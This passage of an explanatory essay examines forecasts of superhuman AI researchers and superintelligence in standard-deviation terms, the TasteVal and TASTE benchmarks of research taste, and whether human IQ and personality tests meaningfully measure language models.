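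The forecast depends heavily on which of Greenblatt's rates is used. If his 1.2 SD per OOM applied to researchers at one company, AI would need about 5 OOMs to get from the level of the best researcher to a SIAR. If each OOM instead improved its rank 20-fold, it would need about 13. At the 2025 pace of about 1.2 OOMs a year, 5 OOMs would take about 4 years and 13 would take about 11.

For ASI, the reference population is harder to specify because professions differ greatly in size and selectivity. The project therefore imagines that everyone who took the SAT had trained for the job, and measures from that group's median. If the group contains 2 million people, roughly one year's candidates, the best is at +4.9 SD and an ASI is at +14.7 SD, a level that about one person in 2 × 10⁴⁸ would reach. Under the operational test, an ASI could do 95% of remote jobs in the United States at this level,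 given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

By these definitions, the AI in Greenblatt's estimate would fall between a SIAR and an ASI. It is about 6 SD above the best person in a field of 2 million, and an ASI would have to be almost 10 SD above. A lead of 6 SD or a little more is enough for a SIAR because, on Greenblatt's rough figures, the best researchers at an AI company are only 3 SD above the median employee.

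### When the project expects these milestones

The project's most recent forecasts concern AI that reaches the top of the human range. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. A SAR can do all of the coding and matches the best human researcher in research taste, which puts its research taste at +3.1 SD on the company scale. A SIAR would still be 6.2 SD above a SAR. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028.

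How long those 6.2 SDs would take depends on whether AI research keeps accelerating. In a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, one of the methods in the November update, superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can sustain the acceleration. That condition was less certain in the project's own December 2025 model, which measured progress by how much AI multiplied the pace of software research. In its median case, if only research taste were improving, each doubling of this multiplier would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would take less time.

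Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, then gave a 30% chance that ASI would arrive within a year of the full automation of coding, and a 60% chance within three years. The model alone gave 26% and 43%. He raised the figures mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

These dates have moved a lot. The December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. At that rate, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, although they expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay it. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their median dates for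 automated coding about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030 respectively, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Lifland's median for a SAR stayed around 2030 until November, when he moved it to 2027.

The main reason for the November change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

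According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to reach this estimate, which is based on scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it. If METR is right, AI companies are moving through the OOMs faster and will reach every milestone sooner. The report doesn't address how many SDs above people each OOM would take an AI. Greenblatt's evidence on that from AI systems comes from Go and from models OpenAI released between 2022 and 2025.

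The forecasters acknowledge other weaknesses. Many of the model's parameters are intuitive guesses, and the ASI date depends on a "very rough" translation from skill at AI research to general ability. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on the speed of takeoff than on the date of automated coding. Since August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) clarified the point, the forecasts have assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. A government-imposed pause would therefore make the dates wrong without refuting the model. The November forecasters published in a hurry, warned of possible errors in the modelling and could not determine why their earlier model had missed the acceleration.

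The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious about the dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as one possibility.

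## What an extra standard deviation is worth

A superintelligent AI researcher, as the AI Futures Project defines it, would be 6.2 SDs above the best researcher at an AI company. We can't tell from that figure alone how much more research the AI would get done, because extra ability makes no difference to the results in some activities, while in others each SD may bring a larger gain than the last.

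### Noughts and crosses, proofreading and invention

Anyone who has worked out noughts and crosses can force a draw, so a machine at +50 SD would draw every game against a careful ten-year-old.

In proofreading, whether the gains from extra SDs level off depends on whether we count misprints caught or misprints missed. Suppose an average proofreader misses 20 misprints in every 100, and each extra SD halves that number. Someone at +1 SD misses 10, someone at +2 SD misses 5, and a machine at +6 SD misses about 0.3. That machine catches almost 20 more misprints in every 100 than the average proofreader, while a machine at +12 SD catches only one more in about 325 than the machine at +6 SD. But the +6 SD machine still misses 64 times as many as the +12 SD machine. That difference hardly matters in a novel, but it could matter in a list of drug doses.

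Invention seems to rise steeply with ability, at least within the human range. The fifty-year study of gifted young people that Sotala cited gives the share of each ability group who hold a patent. If we place the groups on the normal curve, we can work out how much each extra SD multiplied the chance of holding a patent.

| Group | Average ability | Hold a patent | Gain per SD since the row above |
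|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 0 SD | 1% | |
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% | +2.4 SD | 3.8% | × 1.8 |
| Top quarter of the top 1% | +3.1 SD | 7.5% | × 2.5 |
| Top one in 10,000 | +4.0 SD | 19% | × 3.0 |

The gain per SD increases towards the top. Some of the gain may come from opportunity, since children with very high scores often get into better schools and universities. But in 2008, the psychologists Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow compared people from the study who had the same level of degree, and those with higher childhood mathematics scores were still more likely to have patents and scientific publications. The chance of holding a patent can't keep tripling with each SD for long, because it would reach 100% at about +5.5 SD, but the number of patents per person has no such limit.

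The output of scientists is even more uneven. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². By that rule, about 6% of authors write ten or more papers and 0.6% write a hundred or more. On the normal curve these are +1.5 SD and +2.5 SD, so moving up one SD in rank means ten times as many papers. But this ranks people by output, which also depends on luck, reputation, career length and team size. If the correlation between ability and rank in output were 0.3, an extra SD of ability would raise rank by about 0.3 SD and roughly double the number of papers, which is close to the patent figures.

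Greenblatt expects greater ability to bring steep returns in AI research too. In his essay for Redwood Research, he argues that the best scientist at an AI company gets far more out of the same computing power than the median one, so the gains probably don't stop right above the human range. But he thinks they could shrink sharply a little beyond that range, even if comparisons between people show no sign of it.

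### From 3.7 times to 50 times

The AI Futures Model needs a value for each SD because it multiplies research taste by the amount of experimental work that a company gets done. It sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and the taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, or +3.1 SD, at 3.7. It then assumes that each SD multiplies taste by the same factor. For someone s SDs above the median:

value = 3.7^(s / 3.1)

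Each additional SD multiplies the value by about 1.53. At +6.2 SD, the value is 3.7², or about 14. At +9.3 SD, where the superintelligent researcher would be, it is 3.7³, or about 50.

The assumption that each SD multiplies value matters a great deal. If each SD instead added a fixed amount, the median and top researchers would still have values of 1 and 3.7, but an AI at +9.3 SD would have only 9. The two assumptions are hard to tell apart within the human range. At the 90th percentile, multiplying gives 1.7 and adding gives 2.1.

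The project's evidence for a constant factor comes from a survey of 12 people. It used their answers to compare the gain per SD between the 90th percentile and the top researchers with the gain per SD between the median and the top. If the factor is constant, the ratio of the two should be 1. The median was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100. These answers fit the assumption well, but they are the opinions of only 12 people, and the project advised readers not to rely on them heavily. They also cover only the first third of the distance to +9.3 SD.

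Without the model's limit on taste, its formula implies that someone 9 SD above the median would find research ideas 50 times as good. One researcher who went through the model with its creators had no idea whether that was right. The creators replied that the model doesn't follow the formula all the way up. It limits taste, so each SD adds less as an AI approaches the limit, and they regard the formula as a good approximation only around the human range.

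The same researcher questioned how the model combines people's taste. The model replaces everyone the AI surpasses and averages the taste of those who remain. But the best few researchers in a company often choose directions for everyone else, so they may already contribute more than an average reflects. If so, replacing the median researcher with a better AI would change less than the model predicts.

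### When better taste pays for itself

The value of an SD has a large effect on the forecast because better taste helps to build AI with better taste. Let S be software efficiency, the factor by which better algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of computation. In the model,

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose that taste rises in proportion to S^m, while coding speed and computing power stay the same. Research effort then also rises as S^m, and the growth rate varies as S^(m − β). If m is larger than β, each doubling of S takes less time than the one before. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses the term "taste-only singularity" for this case, and the fastest takeoffs in the project's simulations usually depend on it.

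We can calculate m from figures already given. If AI gains 1.2 SD for each tenfold increase in effective compute, as Greenblatt guesses, and each SD multiplies taste by 1.53, then m = 1.2 × log₁₀(1.53), or about 0.22. Doubling effective compute would then raise taste by about 17%.

The SD cancels out of this calculation. With a unit half as large, AI would gain twice as many units per OOM, each unit would multiply taste by only 1.24, and m would still be 0.22. The result depends on how much better research gets with each increase in effective compute, and the SD is only an intermediate step in calculating that improvement.

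The project's earlier forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), skipped this step and measured the gap between researchers on a logarithmic scale of the value of their work. It required the same twofold gap, so if the best researcher is worth 3.7 times the median, a superintelligent one is again worth 3.7³, or about 50, times the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that algorithms would improve 25 times as fast as with human researchers alone once AI matched the best researcher, and 250 times as fast once it was superintelligent. Those figures include the work of many fast copies of the AI as well as better taste.

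Tom Davidson has estimated the gain per OOM directly. He starts with a small improvement in ability and asks how many extra researchers would have the same effect. In his illustration, one SD of ability has the same effect as tripling the staff, which speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5. He then assumes that each further SD speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5. He accepts that perhaps no number of average people could equal a genius, but his method only requires the factor to be the same for every SD.

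His median assumptions imply that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes research four times as fast. When he checked this against a survey of researchers at AI companies and Greenblatt's figures, he got only 2.2. The difference matters a lot over the six OOMs that Greenblatt expects in the first year after full automation:

| Estimate | Gain per OOM | Gain after 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures formula with 1.2 SD per OOM | × 1.7 | × 21 |
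| Davidson's check against the survey | × 2.2 | × 113 |
| Davidson's median assumptions | × 4 | × 4,096 |

The first row covers taste alone and the others cover the pace of research, so they are not directly comparable. Davidson took the lower figure as a sign that he may have given too much weight to ability. But combined with his other assumptions, that figure would make doubling effective training compute less useful than running twice as many copies of the existing AI, which seemed wrong to him.

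Extra ability might even be worth more above the human range than within it. Someone slightly better than their colleagues mostly has ideas that one of them would have had soon anyway, but the first AI to surpass everyone would easily find many ideas that nobody else could have had. Davidson suggested looking for this effect among people by comparing the very best researcher with the tenth best, instead of the median with the best, and guessed that this comparison would raise his estimate. The patent figures also suggest this effect, although they come from a different field and stop at +4 SD.

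METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate research taste from software engineering, so it forecasts only the time until AI automates research. Progress after that could be faster than the model predicts, according to the note, if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

### Measuring the compute that better experiments save

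Forecasters estimated the value of research taste mainly by judgement until October 2026, when *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it. The study gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing which web pages to train a language model on, and recorded how much computation each model or expert needed to reach a given score.

The model under test designs experiments but never writes code. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment and reports the results, and the first model then decides what to try next. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on a single graphics processor or five days have passed. The 24 human experts worked under the same rules, with the same AI writing their code, after a paid literature review of 4 to 16 hours. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt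 became the standard.

If the expert needs 40 hours of computation to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, usually six times on each problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computation as the best expert attempt. Two other models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had multipliers of 1.7 and 1.6, but their intervals included 1.

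Until December 2025 the best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0. Final scores have not accelerated in this way. Measured from a deliberately weak solution, Opus 5.5's final score was only 1.14 times the best expert's, and this ratio has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. As with the proofreader, the measured rate of progress depends on what is counted. Scores tend to rise quickly at the start of a run and slowly near the end, so a model that finishes slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. Steady gains in scores can therefore appear as accelerating savings in computation.

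The AI Futures formula can roughly convert these results into SDs, if we assume that the compute multiplier is equivalent to research taste. A multiplier of 2.3 puts Opus 5.5 about 2 SD above the best expert attempt, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.5 SD. Each doubling of the multiplier adds 1.6 SD. The pace before December 2025 was therefore about 1.4 SD a year, which happens to match Greenblatt's 1.2 SD per OOM at the 2025 rate of 1.2 OOMs a year. The pace since then is about 6.6 SD a year. At that rate, AI would go from the level of the best researcher to that of a superintelligent one in about eleven months. It seems more likely that saving compute on small problems that can be scored quickly is easier than the formula implies.

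Jaffe and Sherburn fed their result into the AI Futures Model differently, by relating the multiplier to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, whereas Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 implied a doubling about every 8 points.

| | Kokotajlo's settings | With the TasteVal rate |
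|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

They describe these as naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. The calculation assumes that the recent rate continues, that it also holds for research on far larger computer systems, and that the unmeasured parts of research taste improve just as fast. The older data would have moved the dates the other way, because each doubling took 15.7 points before December 2025.

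The eight problems are also easier to work on than most research because each comes with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The experts did not attempt these harder versions, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done. The multiplier also varies greatly between problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's figure.

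Most of the progress came from tuning and combining known methods. An AI reviewer found no component that was new to the literature in 540 final submissions by models, or in the experts' submissions. The best experts still had one better habit. They began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

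Other features of the test may understate what AI can do. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly in salary, so a model with the same budget could have done much more. AI companies may also not yet have trained their models specifically to design experiments.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, made AI research taste look much worse. It asked models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. The others scored between 41% and the high fifties, which is within the range of chance for the test's 92 pairs. The estimate for human experts was 77%.

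Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety rated proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. At first, one researcher's preferences matched another's only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements that the researchers were strongly confident in after discussing them with a partner. They then kept only pairs in which the two proposals' ratings differed by at least two points out of five. The 77% is the rate of agreement between the ratings in these pairs and ratings by researchers outside the discussion. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%, according to Anthropic.

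Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question.

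The two results are compatible. Newer models alone don't explain the gap between them, because Claude Opus 5 took both tests. It had a multiplier of 1.3 on TasteVal, slightly above the best expert attempt, but scored near chance on TASTE.

In TasteVal, the model works on a problem someone else chose. It runs more than 20 experiments and gets a score after most of them, so it can recover from a poor first idea. TASTE requires it to judge whether a whole project is worth doing, without trying anything. People find that hard too. The researchers disagreed most often because they expected different results from an experiment or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

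TasteVal also differs from TASTE in that its scores depend on whether the method works, while TASTE rewards agreement with experts. Nobody carried out the TASTE proposals to see which were better, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. That could explain a score somewhat below 77%, but the sensitivity to order shows that current models also make plain mistakes.

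TASTE is therefore weak evidence about the value of the models' choices, but it bears on the part of research taste that Jaffe and Sherburn had to assume was improving at the same rate. If the value of a project is the product of how well someone chose it and how efficiently they ran it, choosing badly could cancel a multiplier of 2.3 on the experiments. An AI with that multiplier would still produce less value than an expert if it picked projects at random and the expert picked ones worth three times as much.

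## Whether a human scale fits a machine's abilities

TasteVal and TASTE are both meant to measure research taste, but Claude Opus 5 kept up with human experts on only one of them. Saying how many SDs such a model is above or below researchers requires two assumptions. The first is that a test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person. The second is that the machine has one general level of ability, so that its results on a few tests can represent its results on others.

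### A digit-span test for a telephone

In a digit-span test, an examiner reads out digits, one per second, and the person repeats them. Most adults manage about seven. The Wechsler tests include this task because people who remember more digits also tend to reason better.

Suppose adults can repeat back seven digits on average, with an SD of one. A phone that records and plays back a million digits is about a million SDs above that average. A digit is as good a unit as a metre per second, but this score doesn't measure how well the phone reasons. In people, digit span depends on attention and working memory, which they also use for reasoning, while the phone uses a storage chip.

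The condition that fails here is measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain it with a simple model of a test score:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the person's ability, α is the score at average ability, λ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and ε is luck. A test is invariant if people and machines of equal ability have the same chance of getting each score, which in this model requires α, λ and the spread of ε to be the same for both. On the digit-span test, α is 7 for people and λ might be half a digit per SD of reasoning ability, while for phones α is a million and λ is zero.

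If only λ is the same in both groups, a higher score indicates more ability within each group, but a gap between their averages could come entirely from a difference in α. To say that machines are 2 SDs above people, we need α to match as well, a condition called scalar invariance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls comparisons between the groups uninterpretable until researchers have shown scalar invariance. To do so, they would have to give the test to many people and many machines, estimate α and λ separately for each group, and check whether the estimates differ.

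### Language models take IQ tests

*The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) compared language models with people on the fourth edition of the Wechsler adult test. Most models reached at least the 99.5th percentile on working memory (+2.6 SD on the normal curve) and at least the 98th on verbal comprehension (+2.1 SD). On perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures, the models that could process images scored between the 0.1th and 10th percentiles (−3.1 to −1.3 SD). Scores from the same generation of models therefore differed by about four to six SDs between parts of one test.

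In digit span, one of the working-memory subtests, a language model receives the digits as text that remains available while it answers, so it is like a person reading them off a card. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) examines how much this matters. In one of its tests, players search for tokens hidden in boxes and must avoid reopening boxes they have already ruled out. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a list of their earlier moves. Models always got the list, yet several scored near zero on the hardest picture version, and GPT-5 rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the pictures. People lost points mainly by forgetting, while models lost them by failing to use information they had been given. A person and a model with the same score could therefore differ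 greatly in the ability the test is meant to measure.

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) also began with the Wechsler test. The researchers left out the processing-speed subtests, which count towards a person's full IQ, and turned 11 others into text or image prompts. Clinical psychologists scored the answers. The researchers then developed a separate set of tests for AI.

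Most of the IQ scores for AI models online come from Tracking AI, a website that gives models the Mensa Norway test, a set of 35 picture puzzles. In April 2026, Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the vision version of GPT-5.4 Pro shared first place with an IQ of 145, according to Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026). The top score in 2025 was 135. An IQ of 145 is +3 SD, but it is also the highest possible score on the test, so a better model would get the same result.

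Another site, AI IQ, gives lower figures. VentureBeat (2026) reported that in mid-May 2026 the site estimated GPT-5.5's IQ at about 136 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's at about 131. Tracking AI had put the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 141, so the two sites differ by about two-thirds of an SD on nearly the same model.

The Mensa Norway puzzles are public, so a model may have been trained on them, and perhaps on their answers. Tracking AI tries to detect this with a second test whose questions have never been online. In 2025, GPT-4o scored 95 on the public test and 64 on the private one, a gap of 2.1 SDs, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. Aigazine reports scores of 136 and 126 for Grok-4 Expert Mode, a gap of 0.7 SDs. Either gap could be due to memorised answers or to harder questions on the private test.

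Models that can't process images need the puzzles in words. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) shows that in June 2025 the ten highest Mensa Norway scores all belonged to text-only models, and versions given the pictures ranked lower. By the following April, a vision model shared first place. Describing a puzzle in words may make it a different test, because whoever writes the description has already picked out the shapes and positions that matter. Haznitrama and colleagues found that people solved 81% of a set of picture puzzles but only about 44% of similar puzzles written as strings of symbols, while models did better with text. Human norms for picture puzzles are therefore of little use for judging a model that solved them in words.

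Jaš (2025) converted models' scores to the normal curve to compare them directly with human norms, and found that many recent models were in the top tenth. This is a comparison of intelligence only if the tests measure the same ability in models as in people (measurement invariance), which the conversion assumes.

### The case against using human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue that it is an error to treat a machine's score on a human test as a measurement of a human trait. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists calibrate each test on a particular human population, and a language model doesn't belong to it. The trait may not exist in a machine, or may take a different form.

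The clearest evidence comes from personality tests. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models personality and risk-taking tests. Between 81% and 90% of the variation among models came from a tendency to favour one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the question. Among people, the figure was 9% to 16%.

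Suppose, for example, that a questionnaire contains the statements "I am talkative" and "I am usually quiet". Most people who agree with one disagree with the other. A model that agrees with both gets a middling score for extraversion, which looks like an ordinary human result but doesn't measure how talkative the model is. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models tended to agree with opposing statements like these. Their answers also didn't group into the five personality traits, as people's answers to the questionnaire do.

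IQ tests are less exposed to this problem, because nobody gets a high score by agreeing with everything or always choosing option C. But their results can also depend on details that have little to do with ability, such as the answer format. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave the same symbol puzzles without answer options, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 56% to 39% while GPT-5's rose from 54% to 61%, reversing their ranking. Compared with the nine people who took the test, Claude went from 0.8 SD above the human average to 0.3 SD below it, and GPT-5 went from 0.7 to 0.9 SD above it.

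Defenders of human tests can reply that a test doesn't need to measure the same thing in humans and machines to be useful. An employer may not care why a test predicts which applicants will do well. Similarly, a model's IQ score would be useful if it predicted how well the model would write software.

Some human tests don't meet even this standard. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in realistic tasks. The scores were moderately consistent across different wordings of the questions, but Sühr and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the scores don't predict behaviour. Tests of ability do better, since models that score well on one usually score well on others.

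But this supports comparing models with each other. To compare a model with a person, we would need the same score to predict the same performance in both. Lawyers who have passed the bar exam seldom invent court cases, whereas AI systems sometimes do. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom an American judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had made up. To predict a model's legal work from its score, we would first need to know how machines with various scores perform, as with Bostrom's imaginary IQ of 6,455. Once we knew that, we wouldn't need the SD among people to make the prediction.

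### A general factor among models

If models have a general level of ability, a model that does well on one test should do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, checked this with results from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. They removed near-copies from a set of 3,862 models, leaving 591, and compared the scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests given to people.

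Other researchers have repeated the exercise with different models and tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) instead of one. Its tests correlated at 0.56 on average, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Later analyses found one dominant factor, as did *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

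| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, adjusted for release date | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| People, typical result | | | 40% to 50% |

Part of the difference from people comes from the tests. Half of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used had at least 300 questions, so luck had little effect on the scores. People would get tired on tests that long. Among the six shortest, the average correlation was lower, at 0.63. None of the tests involved pictures or spatial puzzles, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce a stronger general factor.

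A strong factor among models also needn't be the g factor that psychologists find in people. Among children aged five to fifteen, reading and long jump would correlate strongly because older children are better at both, not because the two rely on a shared talent. The scale of training might play the same role among models as age does among these children. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the common factor may be little more than a combination of model size and the amount of training data. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model's network, although the gains shrank in larger models.

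To remove the part of this effect due to improvement over time, Krakauer fitted a line to each test's scores by release date and looked only at how far each model lay above or below it. The largest factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so improvement over time explains some of that share but not most of it. However, companies release small and large models at the same time, so this correction leaves much of the effect of scale in place. The 19 models are also not independent, since companies build on their earlier models and train on overlapping text.

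Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released since September 2024. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm the change.

He also reports that after he subtracted the general factor from the five-test results, 7 of the 10 correlations between tests became negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation that the general factor hides, but the subtraction would produce a similar average for almost any set of models. When five tests contribute about equally to a factor, the remainders for each model add up to roughly zero, so the average correlation must be close to −0.25. We could learn something about the models only from which tests remain positively correlated, such as competition mathematics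 and graduate-level science.

Even a perfect general factor among models would not tell us where they stand relative to people. Imagine three models with these positions on human norms:

| | Vocabulary | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | +2 SD | −3 SD |
| Model B | +3 SD | −2 SD |
| Model C | +4 SD | −1 SD |

The two tests correlate perfectly, so a single factor accounts for all the differences between the models. But every model scores 5 SDs higher on vocabulary than on picture puzzles, so none of them has a single position on the human scale. Factor analysis doesn't reveal this gap because correlations don't depend on the average score on each test. The 2024 Wechsler results had a gap of this kind.

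### Why the best at one thing are rarely the best at another

People, like machines, don't have a single position on the scale, and the higher someone scores on one test, the further their score on another tends to fall below it. If two tests correlate at 0.5 and the scores follow the normal curve, people at +2 SD on one test average +1 SD on the other, while those at +6 SD average +3 SD. Only about one in 3,800 people at +6 SD on the first test would also reach +6 SD on the second.

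An extreme score on one test tends to go with a less extreme score on another, because it requires both high general ability and a lot of whatever helps on that particular test, and only the general ability carries over. At a correlation of 0.73, the average among Ilić and Gignac's models, +6 SD on one test would go with +4.4 SD on another. The gap between the two scores grows in proportion to the first, so at +20 SD it would be 5.4 SDs.

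"Six SDs above average in intelligence" can therefore describe quite different minds. If every pair of tests in a set of ten correlates at 0.5, a person whose total score is at +6 SD would average about +4.5 SD on the individual tests. A person who scored +6 SD on all ten would have a total at +8.1 SD, which is about three million times as rare on the normal curve.

These figures apply to people, and a machine isn't a random draw from the human population. Its developers can improve one skill without changing another, or train it on everything at once, so its abilities could be further apart than a person's or closer together. A forecaster who extends a trend on one test to +6 SD therefore has no basis for assuming that the machine will score +6 SD on the others.

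### The argument against a single line

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea that AI moves along a line from subhuman to human-level to superhuman. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The number of possible goals and environments is enormous, and there is no single correct way to divide them into tasks or to weight those tasks. Equally reasonable weights can therefore give the same system very different scores.

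A machine might score 8 SD above the human average on verbal tests and 2 SD below it on visual ones. Its average would be +3 SD with equal weights, +6 SD if verbal tests counted for four-fifths of the total, and equal to the human average if visual tests counted for four-fifths.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that using human tasks as the standard only hides the choice of which abilities to measure. Humans are good at learning languages and recognising objects in a cluttered room, and poor at abstract logic and at holding many things in mind. Every human would fail a test designed around some of a dolphin's abilities. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman performance with errors that few people would make.

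They use the same reasoning against people who dismiss AI because of its odd mistakes. Researchers can alter a photograph in ways nobody notices and make an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) mistake one object for another. Some experiments suggest the classifier is responding consistently to real patterns in the image that people can't see. People fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

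The argument is strongest when abilities are as uneven as in the example. Economists also have to choose weights when they calculate the cost of living, but if most prices rise together, any sensible choice gives a similar answer. The high correlations between tests suggest that the choice of weights often matters little when comparing language models with each other. It matters more when comparing models with people, because models have scored far above people on some tests and far below them on others.

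### A score out of 100 for ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify such an uneven profile. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of factor analyses of human test scores. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and 100 points counts as AGI.

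| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

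The zero for storing memories means that neither model could reliably learn something new and keep it, the way a person can hear a story on Monday and retell it on Friday. The scores stop at GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so newer models may have filled some of the gaps.

The total depends on how the abilities are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues weight them equally and add them up, to reward breadth. If they had multiplied the ten scores, on the grounds that a mind without lasting memory can't do most jobs, both models would have received zero.

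The score also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people. GPT-5 gets 10 points for mathematics whether it is slightly better than a well-educated adult or better than every mathematician alive. This suits the definition's purpose, which is to find what models still lack, but a model that scores 100 could be any number of SDs above the human average.

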